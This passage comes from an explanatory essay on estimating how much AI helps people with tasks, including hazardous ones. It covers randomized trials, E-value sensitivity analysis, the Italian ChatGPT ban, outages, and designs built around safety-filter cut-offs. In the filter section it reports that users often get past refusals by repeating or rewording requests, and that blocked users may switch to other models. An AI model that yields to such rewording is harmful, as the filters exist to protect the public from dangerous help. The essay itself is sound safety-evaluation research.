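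Active Site blocked AI tools on its computers and network, and put the two groups in separate rooms. Four of the 69 people in the internet group who answered a survey admitted to using AI, two of them only once. Even if all four had used it as much as the AI group did, the measured gap would be only about 6% too small. Others may have used AI and denied it. Some practitioners suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

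Participants also know whether they have AI, and those without it may get discouraged. In the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. But both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so discouragement probably didn't affect the results much.

Skill at using AI is harder to standardize. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from AI but succeed with it after six months of practice. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training before randomly assigning them to groups. Participants with more AI experience did not clearly benefit more. The estimate suggested they benefited slightly less, but it was too uncertain to settle the question. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, warns that such trials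 may underestimate what AI can do because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model diagnose what was going wrong.

The AI can change during a trial. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week study and to Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Since the whole AI group received them at the same time, the comparison with the internet group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models. Comparing people within the AI group is riskier, because those who left early never had the newer models. Companies can also alter a model without announcing it. One practitioner in the RAND-led interviews noticed that what appeared to be the same model had started refusing more requests. Companies could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed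 version for the length of a study, one of the possible remedies Paskov and colleagues list.

Even if a trial keeps the model versions fixed, its results soon describe old models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Its co-author proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster automated tests that companies run before each release.

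## How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Most comparisons of users and non-users have no experiment to check them against, and researchers can't adjust for traits that nobody recorded. They can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change their conclusion, then judge whether any real trait is that strong. This method is called sensitivity analysis, and it began in a debate about smoking.

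### The argument about smoking

In the 1950s, Hammond and Horn found that smokers had 10.73 times the risk of lung cancer that non-smokers had. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not be the cause, because a gene could make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) replied that such a gene would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, and nobody had found one.

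The gene would also have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Suppose smoking is harmless and only people with the gene get lung cancer. Lung cancer would then be more common among smokers by the same ratio as the gene. If people without the gene sometimes get lung cancer too, the ratio for the disease is smaller than the ratio for the gene. A gene carried by more than about 9% of non-smokers therefore couldn't explain the data, because 10.73 times that share is more than 100% of smokers.

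### A limit on hidden bias

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined both requirements in one formula. Suppose a hidden trait is at most a times as common among users as among non-users, and multiplies the chance of success by at most b. It can then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1).

In the earlier example of hidden motivation, 80% of users and 20% of non-users were highly driven, so a is 4. Driven people succeeded six times as often as the others, so b is 6. The bias could be at most 24/9 = 2.67, and it was actually 2.5.

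The bias stayed below the limit because some users weren't driven. For given values of a and b, the bias is largest when every user has the trait and a fraction 1/a of non-users have it. If people without the trait succeed at rate r without AI, users would succeed at rate br without it and non-users at rate br/a + r(1 − 1/a). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the formula. With the numbers above, 30% of users and 11.25% of non-users would succeed without AI, a ratio of 2.67.

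The limit is never larger than a or b, and is often much smaller. A trait that is twice as common among users and doubles their chance of success can inflate the ratio by at most a third. In the smoking data, even a gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73 could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 5.63, so smoking would still nearly double the risk.

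Earlier methods often assumed there was one hidden trait, that people either had it or didn't, and that it multiplied success by the same amount in both groups. The formula doesn't require any of these assumptions. If there are several hidden traits, a and b refer to combinations of them, so b might compare skilled, motivated people who have money with unskilled, unmotivated people who don't. But using the formula still requires an assumption about which values of a and b are plausible, as Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge.

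### The E-value of the NeuroGrid results

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a summary that doesn't require guessing a and b in advance. The E-value is the size that both would need to be, if they were equal, to explain the whole observed ratio. Setting a = b = E and making the limit equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR, so E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

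If the observed ratio is below 1, researchers use its inverse. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, to allow for chance. For smoking, the E-value is about 21 for the observed ratio and 15.5 for that end of the interval.

In NeuroGrid, 87 of the 120 AI teams and 441 of the 958 human-only teams solved at least one challenge. The risk ratio is 1.58, with a 95% interval of about 1.38 to 1.79. The E-value is about 2.5, which means a hidden trait could explain the result if it were about 2.5 times as common among AI teams and made success about 2.5 times as likely. At the lower limit of the interval, the E-value is about 2.1.

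Differences between the teams could easily have been that large. Suppose AI had no effect, and teams that were serious about competing solved at least one challenge 72.5% of the time, while casual teams did so 10% of the time. If every AI team was serious but only 58% of the human-only teams were, the success rates would be 72.5% and 46%, the same rates Hack The Box found. Seriousness is only 1.7 times as common among the AI teams in this example, which is less than the E-value, but that is enough because serious teams are more than seven times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but the AI teams probably were more committed on average.

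A larger E-value isn't necessarily more reassuring. The AI teams' average solve rate, including teams that solved nothing, was about 2.7 times that of the human-only teams. The same formula works for averages and gives an E-value of 4.8. But skill affects the number of challenges a team solves much more than it affects whether the team solves any. If highly skilled teams solve 20 times as many challenges as weak ones, high skill would need to be only about three times as common among AI teams as among human-only teams to explain the ratio.

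VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) similarly argue in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* that an E-value of 2 is more convincing in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide, because several known risk factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or even ten. For the same reason, VanderWeele and Ding decline to set a cutoff for a "large" E-value.

### What critics say about the E-value

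The simplest objection is that the E-value adds no information. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum point out in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that the E-value rises almost in a straight line with the estimated effect. Two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value, even if one recorded every contestant's past results and the other only their ages.

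VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the E-value is only a transformation, but they think it helps people interpret results. They compare two invented studies that both find a ratio of 1.18, one with an interval of 1.04 to 1.33 and the other 1.12 to 1.24. The E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders as strong as 1.49 are rarer, though many readers would treat the two studies as similar evidence. They also say researchers should interpret an E-value in light of what the study adjusted for. This is a reasonable defense of the calculation, but it means the E-value can't be used on its own.

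Another objection is that many weak confounders can add up. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) tested this with the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. The researchers examined whether patients who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis, and they treated 14 recorded traits as the only confounders. They then left out some of these traits to see what would happen if those traits were hidden.

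| Traits adjusted for | Bias in the estimated ratio | Smallest true ratio the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.13 |
| 5 of 14 | Less than 1% | 0.70 |
| All 14 | None | 1.15 |

With no adjustment, the observed ratio was 1.24 and the E-value was 1.79. The true value of a was at least 9.9 and that of b was about 261, both far above the E-value, yet the bias was small. The most extreme combinations of the 14 traits differ enormously in risk, but very few patients have them, and the formula doesn't account for how rare they are. Assuming that a and b must be below 1.79 therefore leads someone to underestimate hidden confounding, and even someone who correctly guesses that they are huge will overestimate the bias.

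Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, proved that the E-value is "never unnecessarily pessimistic". A confounder as strong as the E-value could always explain the whole association if it were distributed in the worst way. This proof concerns what is logically possible, so it is compatible with the Swedish data, which show that a much stronger set of confounders may explain far less than the whole association.

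VanderWeele and colleagues suggest dividing hidden traits into coarse categories. For example, a researcher could compare the most and least skilled fifths of contestants instead of the single best and worst. Adjusting for five or six such groups often removes at least 90% of the bias from a trait. Sjölander and Greenland accept the logic but doubt that researchers can make good guesses about coarse versions of traits they never measured. Skill may be an exception, because contest organizers could group teams by past results and see how much success varies between the groups.

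Both sides agree that the E-value is most useful when researchers are worried about one particular hidden confounder. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) say that if a study is missing three or four important confounders, researchers probably can't get a reasonable estimate from the data. The raw NeuroGrid comparison does not adjust for skill, effort, money or team size, so even supporters of the E-value would have reason to put little trust in it. A comparison that adjusted for past results and team size would be a better candidate for an E-value.

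Researchers can also misuse the E-value. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers that reported E-values. The median was 1.82 where the researchers considered confounding unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they considered it likely, so their judgments apparently had little to do with the E-value. However, of 69 comparable papers without E-values, 52 didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers name the most likely hidden confounders and compare the E-value with how strongly the recorded traits are associated with success.

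### Three other methods

Linden, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) list many other forms of sensitivity analysis, including methods by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum and the economist Charles Manski. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed another widely used method. Researchers use these three methods to answer different questions, and each requires different information.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the method gives |
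|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum | Results of matched pairs, and how much hidden traits could change the odds of using AI | The largest P-value that such traits would allow |
| Cinelli and Hazlett | A regression estimate, and how much variation a hidden trait could explain | The adjusted estimate, or the strength needed to reduce it to zero |
| Manski | Success rates, and the share of people who use AI when estimating the effect on everyone | The full range of possible effects |

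If no hidden traits affected who used AI, either person in a well-matched pair was equally likely to be the user. In Rosenbaum's method, the researcher supposes hidden traits could make one person's odds of using AI up to Γ (gamma) times the other's. Only pairs in which exactly one person succeeded provide evidence about AI's effect. If AI has no effect, that person would have succeeded with or without it, and the chance that they were the user is at most Γ / (1 + Γ).

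Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and the user succeeded in 70 of them. If Γ is 1, each pair is like a coin flip, and users would succeed in at least 70 pairs about once in 25,000 times. If Γ is 1.5, selection alone could make the user the successful one in up to 60% of pairs, and the chance of at least 70 would be 2.5%. If Γ is 2, that chance rises to about 28%. A hidden trait that raises the odds of using AI by half is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but one that doubles them could.

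In the hidden-motivation example, the odds of using AI were 4 to 1 for driven people and 1 to 4 for the others, so Γ was 16. The method can be too pessimistic because it assumes the hidden trait almost perfectly predicts which person in the pair succeeds. A liking for new software, for example, could strongly affect who uses AI but be only weakly related to success.

Cinelli and Hazlett's method accounts for both associations. It measures them by the share of variation that a hidden trait would explain, after adjusting for the recorded traits, in who uses AI and in who succeeds. The *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents its summary number, the robustness value, alongside the E-value. This is the share q that, if it were the same for both, would reduce the estimated effect to zero. It satisfies

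q² / (1 − q) = r² / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between AI use and success after adjustment. In the unadjusted NeuroGrid data, r is 0.17 and q is about 16%.

Most people have little idea whether 16% is a lot, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the hidden trait with recorded ones. If a team's past results explained 5% of the variation in both AI use and success, a hidden trait would have to be about three times as strong to account for the whole gap. An expert on hacking contests can form an opinion about whether anything matters three times as much as past results.

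The comparison is useful only if the recorded traits are important. Young and Dillon's analysis of the Windows feature was misleadingly reassuring. They used their strongest recorded trait as the benchmark, but even that trait hardly predicted the targeted outcome, so a hidden one could easily have been stronger.

Manski's approach makes no assumption about hidden traits. It replaces each unobserved result with its worst and best possible values. In NeuroGrid, 72.5% of AI teams solved at least one challenge. Without AI, anywhere from 0% to 100% of those same teams could have done so, so the effect on AI teams is between −27.5 and +72.5 percentage points. For a yes-or-no result, this range always spans 100 points and includes zero, so this approach can never prove that AI helps.

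Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. If AI never causes a team to fail, the effect can't be negative. If the AI teams would have done at least as well as the human-only teams even without AI, the effect can't be larger than the raw gap. Under both assumptions, the effect is between 0 and 26.5 points. The second assumption seems reasonable for teams that build hacking agents, but it could be wrong for people who ask a chatbot for help because they are stuck.

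Even with no added assumptions, the upper end of the range is useful when success is rare. If users succeed in four of every 1,000 attempts, AI can account for at most those four successes, so it can't have raised their success rate by more than 0.4 percentage points, however much weaker they are than non-users. This bound requires complete records of users' attempts and successes, and it doesn't limit the risk ratio.

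### Testing against a threshold of concern

An E-value normally measures how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain away the whole observed effect, but a safety decision usually depends on whether the effect is large enough to require action. Suppose a company decides to add safeguards if a model makes success at a hazardous task at least 1.5 times as likely, and a comparison of users with non-users finds a ratio of 3.0. If the true ratio were 1.5, hidden bias would only have to double it to produce that result. Putting 2 into the E-value formula in place of the observed ratio gives 2 + √2, or about 3.4. So a hidden trait's associations with AI use and with success would both need to be about 3.4, compared with about 5.4 to explain away the whole effect.

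If one association is weaker than 3.4, the other has to be stronger. A trait 2.5 times as common among users would have to multiply the chance of success by 6. A trait less than twice as common among users couldn't bring the ratio down to 1.5, no matter how much it affected success.

The hidden-motivation example also had an observed ratio of 3.0, and the true ratio was 1.2. Someone who knew that a was 4 and b was 6 would divide 3.0 by the limit of 2.67 and conclude that the true ratio was at least 1.125. A test against no effect would therefore correctly show that AI helped, but the question is whether the true ratio reached the threshold of 1.5, and a lower bound of 1.125 doesn't show that.

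Companies also need to know whether hidden bias could conceal uplift. If the people who avoid AI are more skilled, the true ratio may be above the threshold even though the observed ratio is below it. In that case, a is how many times as common the trait is among non-users as among users, and researchers multiply the observed ratio by the limit instead of dividing. The table shows how strong both associations would need to be in several cases.

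| Observed ratio | Question | Factor needed | Strength of both associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Could AI have no effect? | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 3.0 | Could the true ratio be as low as 1.5? | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 1.58 (NeuroGrid) | Could the true ratio be as low as 1.5? | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | Could the true ratio be as high as 1.5? | 1.25 | 1.8 |

If the observed ratio is 1.2, a trait that is 1.8 times as common among non-users and makes success 1.8 times as likely could hide a true ratio of 1.5. When driven people avoided AI in the hidden-motivation example, the observed ratio was 0.48. Multiplying that by 2.67 gives a maximum true ratio of 1.28. The researcher could then rule out a true ratio of 1.5, but AI might still have helped, even though it appeared to halve success.

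The usual way of reporting E-values can be especially misleading here. If the confidence interval includes 1, the E-value for the interval is 1, which means that no hidden bias is needed to explain the result. The evidence for uplift is then weak, but uplift could still be large. VanderWeele and Ding warn against confusing weak evidence with a small effect, and suggest calculating how much confounding would move a result near 1 to a level that matters.

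Because the estimate is also subject to chance, a researcher should start from the lower end of the confidence interval to show that uplift exceeds the threshold, and from the upper end to show that it falls short. If the observed ratio is 1.2 with an interval of 0.9 to 1.6, a true ratio of 1.5 is consistent with the data even without hidden bias.

The developers' safety frameworks mostly use phrases such as "significantly help" instead of numbers, so someone has to choose a number before running these tests. For rare, severe harms, that number might be a difference instead of a ratio. Ding and VanderWeele show that the effect on users is at least

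users' success rate − (non-users' success rate × the limit).

Suppose users succeed in four of every 1,000 attempts and non-users in one. With a limit of 2.67, AI accounts for at least 1.3 successes per 1,000 attempts. This minimum is less than half the raw difference of three.

These calculations account for hidden confounders but not for other errors. Undetected AI use, for example, could push the observed ratio below the threshold even if the two groups were equally skilled and motivated.

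## Which other designs could separate AI's effect from its users?

A government ban on a chatbot, a server failure or a shortage of licenses at a company can change people's AI use regardless of what they want. Economists call such events natural experiments if they are unrelated to how well the affected people would otherwise have done. Even without such an event, researchers can compare people with their own earlier results, which removes the effect of any difference between users and non-users that stays the same over time.

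### Following the same people before and after adoption

Suppose users solved 20% of the challenges in a contest before anyone had AI and 35% in a later contest, while non-users went from 10% to 15%. Users lead by 20 points in the later contest, but they already led by 10 points before AI. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the non-users' change from the users' change:

effect on users = (35 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 10 points.

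The non-users' change estimates the effect of everything else that changed between the contests, such as easier challenges. The calculation allows users to be more skilled than non-users throughout, but it assumes they weren't also improving faster for other reasons (the "parallel trends" assumption). It also requires knowing who used AI, which picoCTF's before-and-after comparison doesn't.

The estimate depends on whether "parallel" means that, without AI, both groups' success rates would have risen by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. The non-users' rate rose from 10% to 15%, which is an increase of 5 points, or half. If the users' rate would also have risen by half without AI, it would have reached 30%, and AI's effect is 5 points instead of 10. Results from several earlier contests could show which pattern the groups usually follow.

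*Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) used this method on hedge funds. Funds that adopted generative AI later earned annual returns 3–5% higher than non-adopters did, after adjustment for market conditions. The paper attributes the gain partly to the funds' AI talent. This points to a weakness of the method, because a fund that hires such people may be improving in other ways at the same time.

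The timing of adoption can also make the estimate of AI's effect too high or too low. If people turn to AI after a run of bad luck, their results will probably recover anyway, and the estimate will count that recovery as an effect of AI. If people adopt AI at different times, an analyst may use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. This makes AI look less useful than it is when the early adopters are still getting better with it.

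For hazardous tasks, the main problem with comparing people before and after they start using AI is that first-time offenders have no earlier attempts to compare. Also, someone who takes up AI and crime at the same time has changed in more than one way.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until April 28. Everyone in Italy lost access at once, whatever their skill or motivation. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to study software developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Both papers compared changes in Italy with those in nearby countries, but they reached opposite conclusions about less experienced developers.

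| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four workdays before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Whether a developer produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
| Overall effect of the ban | No clear change | 6.4% fewer contributions |
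| Effect on less experienced developers | About 2 points more likely to produce something, from a base of 23% | 15.2% fewer contributions |

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down. Their estimate for novices' output is borderline statistically significant, but they found clearer evidence that project owners accepted more of the novices' code. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to see the full effect on software projects.

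That can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates show contributions already about 8% lower in the first week of the ban, the week Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain it either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted contributions. The teams also defined experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group includes every account opened since 2017, about half the sample, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter of their sample.

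The 6.4% figure may also be somewhat too large. Bonabi and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and found no statistically significant difference in trends before the ban, but as with balance checks, this doesn't show that the trends were equal. On average, their weekly estimates put Italian developers' output, relative to the others', about 5% lower in the last four weeks before the ban than in the four weeks before that. Measured against those last four weeks alone, it fell by about 4% during the ban.

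Both studies estimate the effect of having access to ChatGPT, not of using it. If a third of Italian developers had been using it, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of roughly 19% among users. Some people also got around the ban, which would make the measured effect too small. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location.

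GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found that contributions fell by 5.2% in projects using only programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using only other languages. If developers had switched to Copilot, contributions would be expected to fall less in the projects it fully supported, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

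*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed companies by about 9% during the ban. This gap reflects what investors expected AI to be worth, which may differ from what people were achieving with it.

We would learn less about serious crime from a ban. Determined offenders would probably be among the first to get around it, and a month in one country would include too few major attacks to compare. A ban on one chatbot also has less effect now that people can switch to others, including models they can run on their own computers.

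### Results that AI could not have affected

Researchers can check for selection by comparing users and non-users on a negative control, which is something AI couldn't have changed. One kind is a placebo test, such as comparing the two groups' results from before AI tools existed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky ran this kind of check by pretending that the ban had happened in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They found no clear effect, which suggests that Italian developers don't behave differently in the run-up to Easter. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they also looked at GitHub activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as making a project public. The ban had almost no effect on those.

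Bonabi and colleagues' data contain another negative control, although the paper doesn't treat it as one. Italian developers had ChatGPT both before the ban and after it ended, so access alone shouldn't make those two periods differ. Contributions were about the same in both, but reviews, bug reports and discussions were 9.6% higher after the ban than before it, relative to the other countries. Bonabi and colleagues count this increase as a benefit of access and suggest that ChatGPT's return freed up time for these activities. But developers had the same help before the ban, so a change unrelated to ChatGPT is at least as plausible an explanation.

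A negative control is only informative if the hidden trait, such as skill, affects it too. Making a project public takes almost no skill, so equal results are weak evidence that two groups are equally skilled. AI must also have no indirect effect on the control. If AI saves contestants time on one challenge, they may solve more of the others, even ones on which AI is useless.

For hazardous tasks, intent is the hardest trait to check this way. Someone who decided last month to attack a company may have been an ordinary contestant in 2021, so their results from that year would not measure how hard they are trying now.

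### Service outages

Outages remove AI for minutes or hours, and they happen often enough to study repeatedly. Singapore Management University reports on research in which ChatGPT outages reduced stock trading by roughly 10% of its average volume. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) estimates that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during outages, and finds no significant effect in a placebo test. These studies show that investors were relying on ChatGPT, but not whether it had been making their trades more successful.

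The key assumption is that outages don't coincide with other changes in what people are doing. If heavy demand causes outages, they will tend to happen when people are more active than usual, which could hide part of the effect of losing AI.

Losing AI suddenly is also different from never having had it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers who gave up language models for four days, and describes gaps in their working routines. Suppose someone would succeed 30% of the time with AI and 20% without it if they had kept up their old methods, but only 10% if they lost access after relying on it for a year. An outage would suggest that AI adds 20 percentage points, but the uplift over a world without AI, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, is 10.

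Short outages can also make AI look less useful than it is, because people can wait. Two hours without a chatbot would hardly affect a fraud or intrusion that takes months. A timed hacking contest is more promising. If an outage happened halfway through, organizers could compare the drop in solves among teams that used the service with any change among teams that didn't.

### Phased releases

Companies often give a new tool to some people before others, which lets researchers compare those who have it with those still waiting. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of these releases, which cost little to study because companies would stagger them anyway. The comparison is fair if the order of access depends on something unrelated to success, such as server capacity, and if people still waiting don't get the tool's help through colleagues who have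 it.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied a release that came close to this ideal. Companies testing Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email and office software, could buy only a few licenses at first. They assigned the licenses to workers at random and kept those assignments for six months. The typical worker in the study had no close coworkers with access, so the benefits were unlikely to spread to the comparison group.

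Companies choose who gets access to hazardous capabilities first. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* invites security researchers and teams to express interest in more capable or permissive models. Customers now need a separate approval, called Daybreak Red, before OpenAI relaxes GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards for their security work. Comparing approved customers with everyone else would mean comparing vetted professionals with a mix of amateurs, students and criminals.

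A company could instead compare approved customers with similar applicants who were still waiting, if the order of approval was arbitrary. But this would estimate the effect on security professionals, not on the people the vetting is meant to keep out.

### Random encouragement

Researchers who can't control who uses AI may still be able to nudge randomly chosen people toward it, for example with a discount or a free subscription. The nudge is an instrumental variable. Adjusting for an instrumental variable can amplify hidden bias, as the earlier example of hidden motivation showed, but researchers can instead use it to avoid that bias.

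In that example, half of the driven people and half of the others got a free AI subscription. AI added 6 points to driven people's success rate and 1 point to the others', or 5 points on average among users, but the raw gap between users and non-users was 20 points. Comparing people by subscription instead of by use gives:

| | Free subscription | No free subscription | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
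| Used AI | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Succeeded | 20.53% | 19.48% | 1.05 points |

The subscription raised the success rate by 1.05 points by getting an extra 30% of people to use AI, so

effect on people persuaded to use AI = 1.05 / 0.30 = 3.5 points.

This is correct for those people, half of whom are driven, but it differs from the 5-point effect on all users. The 35% of people who would use AI without a subscription use it in both groups, and another 35% use it in neither. Their results cancel out when researchers subtract one group's success rate from the other's, so the difference doesn't measure how much AI helps them.

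The method requires that the nudge be unrelated to how well people would otherwise do, affect success only through AI use, and not put anyone off AI. An email that encourages contestants to try AI could break the second requirement by also reminding them to practice.

Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Cui and colleagues in which companies randomly assigned developers access to GitHub Copilot. Not everyone with access used the tool, so the researchers used assignment as the instrument. They estimated that using Copilot increased the number of tasks developers completed by about 26%. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly have been between 6% and 46%.

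Dividing by the change in use also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 people in each group, the 3.5-point estimate in the example would have a standard error of about 6 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 36,000 people per group, and a weaker nudge would require more.

Nobody could ethically encourage people to use AI for a real attack. Even if a company's ordinary discounts happened to reach people at random, they would mostly affect people who were undecided about using AI. Someone determined to carry out an attack may use AI with or without a discount, or avoid it for fear of getting caught, and the estimate would not capture AI's effect on either kind of person.

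### Requests just above and below a safety filter's cut-off

Researchers could compare people whose requests an AI narrowly blocked with people whose requests it narrowly allowed, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. AI companies decide which requests to block using classifiers, programs that score how risky a request looks. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores 0.80 or more. Requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 may be almost identical, but only the first gets an answer. If people can't control their scores precisely, those just below the cut-off should be about as skilled and motivated as those just above it, so a sudden difference in their later success would be due to the AI's help.

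One design compares people on either side of an eligibility cut-off for access to AI. Frank Nagle and colleagues used it to study open-source programmers during GitHub Copilot's launch, as described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond Productivity*. Programmers with access spent more of their time on coding and less on managing projects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the change was especially large among less able programmers, but warns that natural experiments often lack detailed data on how well people performed each task.

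Others have applied the design to automated moderation. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) studied software that flags Wikipedia edits when their scores pass certain cut-offs. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used data on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook used a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement, then hid those above one cut-off and deleted those above a higher one. People whose comments scored just above the deletion cut-off later broke the rules less often than people whose comments scored just below it. Hiding comments had no clear effect.

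No one appears to have published such a study of an AI model's safety filter. One could be valuable because the company wouldn't have to let any dangerous requests through for research. For example, a company could work with the organizers of a hacking contest to link contestants' filter scores to their results, with the contestants' permission. Studying real crimes would be much harder, because companies can rarely tell from their logs whether a project succeeded.

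One obstacle is that users can reword a request after a refusal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) analyzed chat logs of people asking for stories. After a sensitive request was refused, 17% of the next prompts repeated an earlier one, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of the repeated requests got past the refusal. These figures don't include people who substantially reworded their requests.

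Researchers could handle this by using only the score of each person's first borderline request, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments. Near the cut-off, whether that request is blocked is then close to random, and a block makes the person less likely to get AI's help. If 90% of people just below the cut-off eventually get help, and 60% of those just above it do, researchers would divide the difference in success between the two groups by 0.3, the difference in the share who got help. But people who have learned how to stay just below the cut-off may be unusually skilled or determined. A cluster of requests right under it would suggest that some people have learned to do this.

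When filters flag certain requests to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, a less capable model answers instead by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. OpenAI lets people retry some flagged requests with a weaker model. The cut-off would then measure the advantage of a stronger model over a weaker one, as METR's pilot did, not uplift over having no AI. People could also use another company's model.

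The filter's decision may also depend on the account that sent the request. Anthropic considers signs of how trustworthy an account is, and OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account with many recent flags. Researchers would need to know the full rule, because otherwise two requests with the same score could come from people with very different histories.

Finally, the result would apply only to borderline requests. An AI model might help little with those but a great deal with requests far above the cut-off, which the filter always blocks. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study.

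### Combining a log, an experiment and replayed answers

A company's log is large but biased by people's choices. A small experiment avoids this selection bias but gives noisy results. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines the two with stored requests, a source particular to AI, which researchers can rerun on any model to see what it would have answered.

They begin with the experiment, which assigns models to people at random and records how well each answer served them. From this, researchers learn how to score an answer to a given request. They then replay the requests on each model and average the scores of its answers:

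value of a model on a request = average experimental score of the answers it gives when replayed.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, the experiment and the replay are enough to identify how well each model would serve people. Adding the log can make the estimate more precise, but the log can't replace the experiment, no matter how large it is.

They tested this on news summaries, using a log of 2,000 records that they had built from stored answers. The log helped mainly when experimental data were scarce. With only 20 randomized results, the best methods that used the log recommended models whose summaries fell on average 0.013 short of the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for methods that used only the experiment. With 200 randomized results, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.012 compared with 0.013.

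The method compares models with each other rather than with working without AI, because researchers can replay a model's answer but not what a person would have done without it. To make that comparison, they would have to assign some participants to work without AI, and that experiment alone would be enough to estimate uplift.

The proof also assumes that a model's answer depends only on the model and the recorded request, not on any hidden trait of the user. This is reasonable for a single question. In a longer conversation, a skilled person notices mistakes and asks better follow-up questions, so later answers depend partly on that skill. Jin and Syrgkanis state that their assumption generally fails in such cases, which would include most serious attempts at a hazardous task.

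Replaying old requests on the latest model would be much cheaper than running another trial, but the scoring works only for the kinds of answers that appeared in the experiment. If a new model gives far better advice than any participant received, the experiment provides no evidence of how much that advice would help.
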